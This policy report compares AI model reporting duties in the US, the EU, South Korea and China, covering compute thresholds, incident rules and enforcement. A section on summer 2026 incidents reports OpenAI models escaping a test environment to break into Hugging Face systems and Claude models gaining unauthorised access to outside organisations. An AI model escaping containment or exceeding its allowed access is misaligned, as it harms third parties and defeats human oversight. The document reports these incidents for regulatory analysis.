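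Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). In it he wrote that existing policies "act as barriers to American AI innovation" and that AI systems must be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". A White House fact sheet called Biden's requirements for AI companies unnecessarily burdensome.

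The complaint about ideology doesn't apply to the reporting duty, which concerned weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade human control. The complaint about burden was relevant, but the evidence for it was thin, since even the trade groups had named no model that the survey delayed. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration argued more convincingly that Biden's order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". Companies had some reason to fear the rules that might follow more than the paperwork itself.

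Trump could have kept the reporting duty and revoked the rest of Biden's order. He left another of Biden's AI orders, on building data centres, in force until July 2025. Supporters of reporting, such as the Center for AI Policy, had been asking Congress to keep the requirement.

The loss was larger because the reporting duty ended just as models above 10^26 operations began to appear. BIS had spent a year preparing to collect reports on models of that size. In February 2025, four weeks after the revocation, xAI released Grok-3, the earliest such model on Epoch AI's list.

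### What the revocation did in law

Biden's order had instructed the commerce secretary to require reports. The revocation removed that instruction and the interim thresholds, so a company whose training run passed 10^26 operations on 21 January had no federal duty to report it.

Revoking an order doesn't automatically undo what agencies have already done under it. In section 5 of Executive Order 14179, Trump therefore told three advisers to review every action taken under Biden's order and identify any that conflicted with his new policy of "global AI dominance". Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law", and grant every available exemption until they had finished. The legal qualification was necessary because an agency can't drop a final rule simply because the president asks.

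Lawyers were unsure how far the review would reach. The law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth wrote in *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain* (National Law Review, 2025) that it was unclear which ongoing work should stop and whether final rules based partly on Biden's order were affected.

The quarterly reporting rule that BIS proposed in September 2024 was an easier case, because a proposed rule isn't binding. BIS never finalized it, but it is unclear whether the bureau formally withdrew it. No withdrawal notice has come to light, and an agency can leave a proposal pending for years without withdrawing it. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) lists the rule as proposed, but the entry is based on a copy from November 2024, so it can't show whether BIS withdrew the rule later.

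A formal withdrawal would make little practical difference. BIS defined "dual-use foundation model" in the draft itself, so the text can be understood without the revoked order. The draft also cites three legal authorities: the Defense Production Act, Biden's order, and Executive Order 13603, which President Obama used in 2012 to delegate many of the Act's powers to federal departments. A future administration could delete the reference to Biden's order and still have a legal basis, but it would probably want new comments because the industry has changed a lot since October 2024.

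For the same reason, BIS kept its power to send surveys, and it could have sent AI companies another questionnaire on 21 January 2025. But it was no longer instructed to, and within three days the president had adopted a policy that discouraged doing so.

### The answers from 2024

The companies' answers remained confidential after the revocation because they are protected by the Defense Production Act, which Trump's orders did not change. Anyone who breaches this confidentiality faces a fine of up to $10,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

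The public does not know what BIS did with the answers after January 2025. Federal records law restricts what agencies may destroy, so the answers are probably still in the bureau's files. They would be of limited use now, because training plans from early 2024 were out of date within a year and officials can learn little about 2026 models from red-team results for a model of that period.

### A power that keeps expiring

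Section 705, the part of the Defense Production Act that Biden had used, remained law, so a later president could order another AI survey without asking Congress. But most of the Act expires unless Congress keeps renewing it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists the few provisions that are exempt, and section 705 is not among them.

Congress has renewed the Defense Production Act at least 53 times since 1950, but it let most of its powers lapse in October and November 2025. If Trump had kept Biden's reporting duty, BIS would have had no clear authority to demand new reports during those weeks.

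In early September 2026 Trump signed another short renewal of the government's defence production powers as part of a stopgap spending law, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026). The draft text, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moves the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026. The power to compel reports therefore had five days left on 6 December, though another extension seems likely given the past renewals.

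A House bill, the DPA Modernization Act, would renew the Defense Production Act until September 2031. It would also raise the maximum fine for refusing to answer from $10,000 to $100,000 and create a subcommittee to study how emerging technologies, including AI, affect national defence. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026, so its Republican members voted to keep a power that other Republicans had accused Biden of abusing. By mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate.

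### Why a final rule is harder to remove

An executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch, and the next president can cancel it with a signature, without a vote or public comment. A final rule binds companies directly, and an agency normally has to make another rule to remove it, giving reasons that a court can review. Congress must pass a bill to repeal a statute, and the president must sign it or two-thirds of each house must vote to override a veto.

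BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, an export control rule, in mid-January 2025, in the last days of Biden's term. It sorted countries into three tiers and limited how many advanced chips most of them could buy. Data centre companies could raise the caps on middle-tier countries by meeting security standards and accepting strict reporting rules, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

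The rule also contained the first American export control on model weights. A developer would have needed a licence to send the weights of some models trained with more than 10^26 operations to another country, for example to a data centre there. The Bureau of Industry and Security limited the requirement to certain advanced "closed-weight" models, whose developers keep the weights private; it would have been pointless for weights that anyone can download.

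The export licence requirement was a heavier burden than the reporting duty, because a company would have had to wait for permission. It survived the revocation of Biden's order because BIS had issued it as a rule under its export control powers. Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025.

Two days before that date, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it had begun to rescind the rule. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) reported that Jeffery Kessler, the head of the bureau, told enforcement officials not to apply it. BIS argued that the rule would have "stifled American innovation" and harmed relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier.

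The announcement didn't remove the rule from the regulations, which left companies in an awkward position. Felice Laird, a trade consultant and former Commerce Department official, told a government advisory committee in June, "Either fix it or don't." She said she would advise a company to comply with the rules as published, according to Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025).

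In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the May announcement was a rule. Under the Congressional Review Act, agencies must submit new rules to Congress, which can overturn them by simple majorities. GAO found that the planned rescission was not yet a final action. However, it decided that the instruction not to enforce the Diffusion Rule was a rule under the Act, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Commerce Department had not submitted the instruction to Congress.

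The administration also had trouble replacing the rule, and in March 2026 it withdrew a planned replacement. A former official told Reuters that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration (Freifeld 2026). The Commerce Department had promised that any new rules would look nothing like Biden's "burdensome" framework, but people familiar with the draft thought it seemed quite burdensome too.

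BIS rescinded the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 as part of its new rule on remote access to chips. The new rule also deleted the control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The disagreement had evidently continued, since BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the new rule and directed BIS to issue it, as WilmerHale noted. The formal rescission came 18 months after it was first announced, whereas Trump had removed the reporting duty in a day.

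A final reporting rule would probably have followed a similar course, staying in the regulations for months or years while officials declined to enforce it. Its supporters would still have benefited somewhat, because cautious companies might have kept reporting, as Laird's advice suggests. But BIS would have received far fewer reports than the rule required, and it could have ignored the ones that arrived.

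Finishing the rule in Biden's last weeks would also have been risky, because the new Congress could have overturned it under the Congressional Review Act. BIS then could not have issued a substantially similar rule unless Congress passed a new law authorizing it. Since BIS left its rule as a proposal, a later administration remains free to try again.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The US AI Safety Institute, the government's model-testing body, also outlasted Biden's order. The Commerce Department had set it up within NIST in late 2023. Biden's order didn't mention the institute, so the revocation didn't close it. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements giving the institute access to their major new models before and after release.

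On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. He complained that censorship and regulation had for too long been imposed in the name of national security. Much of the institute's work continued under the new name. Lutnick asked CAISI to make voluntary agreements with developers and to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, which overlap heavily with the red-team subjects in Biden's order. The AI Action Plan that Trump had requested in Executive Order 14179 assigned CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers.

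Voluntary testing has an advantage over the reporting duty that Trump revoked, because a government tester with access to the models can put the same questions to all of them, whereas Biden's order relied on each company's own tests. The government can test open models without an agreement. In September 2025, CAISI published its tests of models from DeepSeek, whose weights anyone can download.

A developer that keeps its weights private can refuse voluntary testing or stop cooperating later. When xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, the US AI Safety Institute had announced agreements only with OpenAI and Anthropic, so it had no agreed access to the largest model then known. Testing a finished model also doesn't tell officials when the developer plans its next training run, how many chips it owns or how well it guards its weights, all of which Biden's order had covered. The government relied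 on voluntary agreements again when it expanded testing in 2026.

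## The European Union's reporting duties, 2024 to 2026

A European reporting duty took effect on 2 August 2025, just over six months after President Trump revoked the American one. It is part of the AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, which the European Parliament and the EU's member governments adopted in 2024. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules for general-purpose AI models, the EU's name for foundation models, did not apply until a year later. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office and has been able to fine companies since 2 August 2026.

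This duty is in a statute, so no European leader can cancel it alone. Most of the Act concerns "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and the rules for models are in a separate chapter. Companies asked for a delay to both parts and eventually got one for high-risk systems only.

### Which models the Act covers

A company must comply if it offers a general-purpose model in the EU, free or for payment, wherever the company is based. Putting the model in a chatbot, selling access to it or uploading it for download all count. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also cover a model that a company uses only internally, if the company needs it to provide a service to others. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission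 bases its enforcement on them.

The Act defines a general-purpose model by the range of tasks it can do competently, which is hard to measure, so the Commission added a rule of thumb. A model probably qualifies if its developer trained it with more than 10^23 operations and it can produce language, or make images or video from text. The Commission suggested 10^22 in its first draft, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). It raised the figure after deciding that the smallest models among its examples, which academic and non-profit groups had trained for research, weren't typical of what the Act should regulate. The rules don't cover narrow models, whatever their size, such as a chess program trained with 10^24 operations.

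The heavier duties apply only to models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model belongs in this group if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has such abilities. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts.

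The power to designate models is the Act's main protection against a dangerous model that took little compute to train. But an internal Commission note from early 2026 listed work on the criteria for systemic risk among the tasks to postpone, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). For now, the Act relies almost entirely on the compute threshold to identify models with systemic risk.

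### Notifying the Commission

Article 52 gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission after a model's training compute passes 10^25 operations, or after the developer learns that it will. Since developers reserve their chips in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main pre-training run begins. If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer must keep checking the total while it develops the model.

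The training compute total includes pre-training, reinforcement learning and generating private synthetic data. A developer that merges the weights of several models must add up the compute for all of them. It can leave out training reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning.

Suppose that in January 2026 a company plans a model with 100 billion active weights. It wants to pre-train the model on 12 trillion tokens, including private synthetic text written by an earlier model of the same size, and then apply reinforcement learning. In May, after pre-training is finished, the managers decide to triple the amount of reinforcement learning.

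| Part of the work | Operations per weight per token | January plan | May plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 12 trillion tokens | 6 | 7.2 × 10^24 | 7.2 × 10^24 |
| Writing 5 trillion synthetic tokens | 2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| Reinforcement learning on 1 trillion tokens, later 3 trillion | 10 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| Total | | 9.2 × 10^24 | 1.12 × 10^25 |

The January total is below the threshold, so the company can start training without sending a notice, though this is a little risky. An estimate of 9.2 × 10^24 could meet the Commission's 30% accuracy standard even if the true figure were about 1.2 × 10^25. The Commission wants a notice when a model is "reasonably likely" to cross the threshold, so a cautious company would send one in January.

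If the managers decide on 4 May, they know from that day that the model will cross the threshold, although the extra training hasn't happened yet. The notice is due by 18 May. It must give the total to two significant figures, in this case 1.1 × 10^25, and explain how the company estimated it. The company files it through EU SEND, a secure platform that the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* tells developers to use for all such documents.

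The notice has to include much less than BIS wanted to know. It doesn't have to cover cybersecurity, ownership of the weights or test results, all of which the EU deals with in other documents. But officials do learn from it that a large model is coming, usually months before its release. A company that fails to send a notice risks a fine, and the Commission can classify the model without one.

The company can argue in its notice that the model doesn't pose systemic risk despite its training compute. The usual argument would be that the model is not among the most advanced, and the company has to supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark scores. The Commission's standard for "most advanced" rises as models improve, and it also considers how far a model exceeds the threshold. The company in this example would have a plausible case, since the largest known training run used about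 45 times as much compute. Its benchmark scores should matter more, though, because Anthropic has shown that a model can be among the most advanced with much less compute than the largest runs.

A company can't avoid the classification by pointing to its safeguards, because the Commission considers that a capable model with good safeguards still has risks the developer must keep managing. A company that contests the classification must still meet the duties until the Commission accepts its argument.

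### Companies that modify someone else's model

Most companies that adapt an existing model take on no duties. The European Commission considers a company responsible for a modified model if the modification used more than a third as much compute as the original training. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. If the company can't find out or estimate the original total, the limit is a third of the relevant EU threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other.

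In July 2025, the Commission thought that few modifications would meet the one-third test. Reinforcement learning has since made large modifications more common. Cursor, which did most of the training for Composer 2.5 itself, would be responsible for that model in Europe under this test.

A company that modifies an ordinary model past the limit only has to document its own changes. If the original model has systemic risk, the modified one is presumed to have it too, and the company must notify the Commission and take on the full set of duties.

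The weakness of this rule is that compute measures how much training a company did but is a poor measure of what the training changed. Fine-tuning a model to remove its safeguards takes a tiny fraction of the original compute, yet it could increase the danger more than months of extra training in coding. The Commission calls the one-third figure "indicative", and its underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission could therefore act against a small but dangerous modification, but most companies will probably rely on the number.

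### Documentation, tests and incident reports

Article 53 requires developers to keep technical documentation for each general-purpose model. Annex XI to the Act lists the minimum contents, which include the model's architecture, number of parameters, training method, training data, training compute, training time and energy use. For a model with systemic risk, the developer must also describe its evaluations, their results and any red-teaming.

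Developers must keep this documentation up to date and provide it when the AI Office or a national authority asks, but they don't have to file it automatically. Companies that build products on the model receive a narrower set of information, and the public gets only a summary of the training content. Outside researchers therefore still have to estimate training compute, although regulators can request the figures.

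Developers that release a model openly and free of charge don't need to keep the technical documentation, unless the model has systemic risk. The Commission doesn't count a licence as open if it requires separate permission once a product has more than a certain number of users, as Meta's Llama licence does.

Article 55 adds four duties for developers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (the Act's term for red-teaming), assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The duty to test is the biggest difference from the American rules of 2023 and 2024, which required no tests.

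The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Lawmakers wrote that definition for AI systems, and it fits models badly because the theft of a model's weights causes no immediate harm. The Commission therefore also counts serious cybersecurity breaches, including when a model copies its own weights to an outside computer.

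Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 comply with the rules. This extension covers the models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list and Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. The Commission treats everything a company later builds from the same pre-training run as the same model. A developer could therefore apparently release a much-improved version in 2026 and still rely on the 2027 deadline. This is a large gap, because so much of the improvement in models now comes after pre-training.

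### The Code of Practice

The Act describes these duties in a few lines each. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, explains how to carry them out. Signing is voluntary. When the Commission monitors signatories, it mainly checks whether they follow the Code, and it may count their doing so in their favour when setting a fine. A company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information.

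The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The transparency chapter contains a Model Documentation Form, which lists the items from Annex XI and marks which are for the AI Office, national authorities or companies building on the model. Signatories keep old versions of the completed form for ten years after the model goes on the market. Because the form is standard, officials can compare developers' answers.

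The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories send the AI Office two documents under it:

- The Safety and Security Framework sets out how the company will test for dangerous abilities and what level of risk it will accept. It is due within four weeks of the notice to the Commission. The company in the example above, having notified on 18 May, would have to finish it by 15 June and send it within five working days.
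- The Model Report covers one particular model. It describes the model, the tests and their results, the safeguards and any work by outside evaluators, and it explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. It is due by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 working days later if the company sends an interim report first.

The company doesn't have to wait for the AI Office to approve either document, so this isn't a licensing system. But officials receive the full reasoning behind a release at about the time it happens, and can then ask questions.

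Signatories must examine four kinds of risk in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The Code also requires companies to submit a first report of a serious incident within two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

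Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI all signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Google signed but warned that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It called the copyright rules an overreach and said other parts would harm innovation.

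Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The second complaint has some merit, because the Act doesn't mention a Model Report or a five-day deadline. But the Act does require evaluations, risk reduction and incident reports, so Meta must still explain to the AI Office how it does these things, though not in the Code's format or by its deadlines.

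xAI rejected the chapters on documentation and copyright but accepted the one that requires it to send its safety results to a regulator. American critics had said safety reporting was the part that would chill innovation.

### The campaign for delay

In early July 2025, a month before the rules for general-purpose models took effect, the heads of more than 40 European companies asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on the Act for two years. The companies included Airbus, the chip equipment maker ASML, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral. The executives complained that the EU's digital rules were unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex, and wanted the delay to cover both the high-risk rules and the rules for general-purpose models. The next day, a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, ruled out any pause or grace period.

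The case for a delay was stronger for high-risk systems, because the technical standards that companies would need to comply weren't ready and thousands of ordinary businesses had to work out whether the rules applied to them. The model rules covered far fewer companies, and these received their Code that month, only three weeks before the duties began. Mistral had asked for the delay but signed the Code.

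In November 2025 the Commission gave way on high-risk systems and proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that became Regulation 2026/1744 and entered into force on 27 July 2026. The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content of people without their consent.

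The Omnibus did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models. While it was still a proposal, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that the delay wouldn't directly affect the AI Office's powers over model developers, and those powers began on 2 August 2026 as planned. The Omnibus also gave the office new enforcement powers, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. These powers appear to cover AI systems, such as a chatbot built by the company that made the underlying model. The office can now inspect the premises of the companies behind such systems and interview people there, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

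France and Germany also lobbied the Commission to raise the compute threshold to spare local firms, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, without reopening the AI Act itself. It was due to brief member governments on its plans in September 2025. By April 2026 it still hadn't committed to a change, even though tens of models were about to cross the threshold, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. The threshold was still 10^25 when enforcement began.

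### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office can now demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion.

Officials prefer to talk with developers before fining them. In the year before August 2026, the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with developers. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these as the European Commission's "first tool of choice". The Commission plans to use formal powers when the dialogues fail.

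The AI Office took its first formal step on 24 August 2026, when it sent requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU. Mondaq gives 29 August, but that must be wrong, because Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on the 26th in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

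One set of requests covered security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said these went to developers of the most advanced models. The other set went to companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in the dialogues. A year after the duties began, more than 30 companies were apparently ignoring one of the simplest. The requests are a preliminary step, and no fine against a model developer is publicly known as of 6 December 2026.

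The Act also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. It doesn't appear to have done so. Its enforcement announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), describes complaint and whistleblower tools but mentions no list. Outsiders therefore can't check whether a company has notified the Commission of a particular model, or whether the Commission has accepted an argument that a model above 10^25 poses no systemic risk. Publishing the names of models already on sale would reveal few trade secrets.

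The AI Office may not have enough people for the work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Earlier that year, Pisonero Hernández of the news agency Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. If tens of models cross the threshold, the office will have roughly one evaluator per model, and each model comes with a report that took its developer months to prepare.

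The Commission also faces political pressure. After it said it would fine Google €890 million under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. Before the powers took effect, researchers and campaign groups urged the Commission to use them with confidence. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of those groups, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

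### The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 were the first real test of the rules. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a library of open models. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Commission officials said that both companies had told them about the incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

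In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) recounts that the companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Among other things, officials want to know whether developers run their models in environments the models can't escape.

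The companies may not have had to report anything. Lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption puts model testing outside the AI Office's authority. The text gives them some support, since its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and the Act also excludes testing before release.

The Commission holds that a model's lifecycle begins with its main pre-training run, and that a developer must manage systemic risks from then on. Article 52 supports this reading, because a duty to notify the Commission during training would make little sense if the Act didn't apply to a model until its release. But a duty to announce a model is very different from a duty to report what goes wrong in a laboratory, and the Commission's guidelines can't settle the matter. The lawyers' argument is weaker if the model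 was already on sale in Europe, or if the test affected real outside systems, since the Act doesn't exempt testing in real-world conditions.

Herbosch and Bastians (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that similar future incidents may fall outside the duty. This is a serious gap, because developers try out a model's most dangerous abilities in tests, often before release. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents that outside victims could have discovered anyway. A developer whose model escaped without harming anyone else would have less reason to disclose it.

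## Reporting duties in South Korea and China

South Korea's reporting duty, in Article 32 of the AI Basic Act, took effect on 22 January 2026. Its compute threshold is ten times the EU's. The National Assembly passed the Act in December 2024. Kim Kyeong-man, who heads AI policy at the Ministry of Science and ICT, said over 80% of the Act's provisions promote AI rather than regulate it, according to ZDNet Korea's *정부 "AI기본법, 위험 대비 제도일 뿐…과도 규제 아냐"* (2026).

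### What Article 32 requires

The Act's enforcement decree covers systems that took at least 10^26 operations to train, use the most advanced AI technology, and pose a risk of broad and serious effects on people's lives, physical safety or basic rights. A company whose system meets all three conditions must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. It must then send the results to the science minister (김, 2026, *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*).

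The ministry chose 10^26 operations partly because the United States had used that figure. A system must meet every condition, so the law doesn't cover a frontier model trained with fewer operations, like most of the Claude models of 2026, however dangerous it is. A larger model could also stop being covered once it is no longer among the most advanced. Unlike the European Commission, the Korean ministry can't designate a model below its threshold.

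The ministry published guidelines on the duty the day the Act took effect, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT released artificial intelligence safety assurance guidelines*. The binding details go in a separate notice. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes an early draft that gave companies three months to report after confirmation that a system was covered. After that, the draft required reports every year, within a month of a material change, and within seven days of a serious incident.

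The ministry consulted on another draft in August 2026. BSA (2026), a software trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, objected to much of it. The draft counts all training-related computation, including data preparation and fine-tuning, but lets a company leave out work that made no "substantial contribution" to the model's abilities. The draft doesn't define that phrase, so two companies could report different totals for the same work.

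BSA also objected to how the rules treat companies that modify someone else's model. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another company adds 2 × 10^25, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^26. The second company could take on all the duties while the original developer has none. BSA argued that the second company can't assess risks from training it never saw. This is a fair point about training data, but the second company can still test what the finished model can do, and nobody else would have a duty to test it.

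For safety incidents, the August draft requires a first report within 24 hours, an account of the initial response within seven days and a full explanation within 15 days. These deadlines are closer to Europe's than BSA suggested. BSA called them much shorter, but it cited the EU deadlines for high-risk systems such as recruitment software. The EU's Code of Practice gives developers of the largest models two days to report a critical infrastructure failure.

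BSA's complaint about the definition of an incident is stronger. The draft counts any infringement of fundamental rights through a malfunction as an incident, and the Korean constitution's list of rights includes privacy, property and freedom of occupation. A company could reasonably wonder whether one false statement about a person counts. BSA also warned that companies might look for fewer risks so that they have fewer incidents to report.

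### Fines, the grace period and the missing models

If a company doesn't send its results to the minister, the ministry can investigate and order it to comply, and the company risks a fine only if it ignores the order, according to Chambers' *A New Era for AI*. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,300), enough to rent 100,000 H100s for about seven minutes at $1.80 an hour per chip. Companies face no criminal penalties for breaking the rules, according to the Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*.

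The ministry promised a grace period of at least one year for these fines, which it may extend, and said it would advise companies during that time instead of investigating them. It made an exception for deaths and serious violations of human rights, according to ZDNet Korea's *정부, AI기본법 시행 임박…"AI 산업 진흥·신뢰 우선"* (2026).

The grace period followed months of industry complaints. The Startup Alliance, which represents young Korean companies, surveyed 101 AI start-ups and found that 98% had no system for complying with the Act. In *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law*, Mok (2026) quotes the alliance's co-head, Lim Jung-wook, asking, "Why do we have to be the first to do this?" In December 2025, BSA (2025) urged the ministry to suspend the obligations on businesses.

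Most of this pressure had little to do with frontier models. SBS's *AI 기본법 시행 앞두고…정부 "규제보다 진흥"* reported that start-ups worried about rules on labelling AI content, disclosing datasets and "high-impact" AI, the Act's term for systems used in sensitive areas such as health care and lending. The ministry estimated that the Act applied to about 1,800 companies, almost none of which could afford a training run of 10^26 operations. CCIA (2025) also concentrated on labelling and high-impact systems. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), however, criticized the compute threshold as blunt. The ministry could have delayed the other rules and enforced Article 32 from the start, since the few companies that might meet its conditions needed the extra time least.

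Civil society groups made the opposite complaint, calling the regulation "virtually non-existent", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope*.

In January 2026 the South Korean government said that no model in Korea or abroad met the conditions of Article 32. Vice-minister Ryu Je-myung described the duty as a precaution against "superintelligence-level" AI and said that no such system, trained with around 10^26 operations, existed, according to ZDNet Korea's *글로벌진출 위해 AI신뢰 갖춰야...정부, 기업 지원하겠다* (2026).

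This was almost certainly wrong about compute. Epoch AI's estimates put xAI's Grok-3 and Grok 4 at more than four times the threshold, and both were on sale before the Act took effect. The ministry could argue that these models failed one of the other conditions. But if it reserves "most advanced technology" for superintelligence, Article 32 will cover no models for as long as officials can deny that superintelligence exists. As of 6 December 2026, no covered model is publicly known. A working group that the ministry set up in March is reconsidering the Act, including whether to keep the compute threshold.

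### China's filing system

China regulates generative AI services offered to the public, regardless of model size. The country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, and six other agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in July 2023, effective that August. Under Article 17, providers of services able to influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file with the regulator. In practice, this covers almost any chatbot open to the public. The measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public.

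The company assesses its own service and sends the report to the CAC's provincial office, along with its test questions and list of blocked keywords. Provincial officials check the documents and try out the model, and the national CAC makes the final decision. Officials call this "filing", but it works much like a licence because a company can't open its service to the public until the CAC approves the filing. Baidu, the Chinese search company, demonstrated its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 and opened it to everyone on 31 August, after officials approved it.

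By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the process, and the total passed 600 in November 2025. Several hundred more apps that rely on a model already filed had completed a simpler registration with provincial offices.

The main tests come from a technical document, TC260-003, that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced it in November 2025 and kept the same general approach. The 2024 document set these minimums:

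| What the company checks | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to general test questions | 1,000, from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |

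The questions must cover 31 risks, 17 of which concern either discrimination or content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state or divide the country. The general bank must include at least 50 questions on each of these 17 risks and at least 20 on each of the others, which include breaches of trade secrets and privacy. The questions that a model should answer cover sensitive subjects such as China's political system and history, so a company cannot pass by making its model refuse everything political.

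A 90% pass mark makes some sense here because one offensive answer does limited harm. It would make much less sense for testing whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, where a single good answer could be enough.

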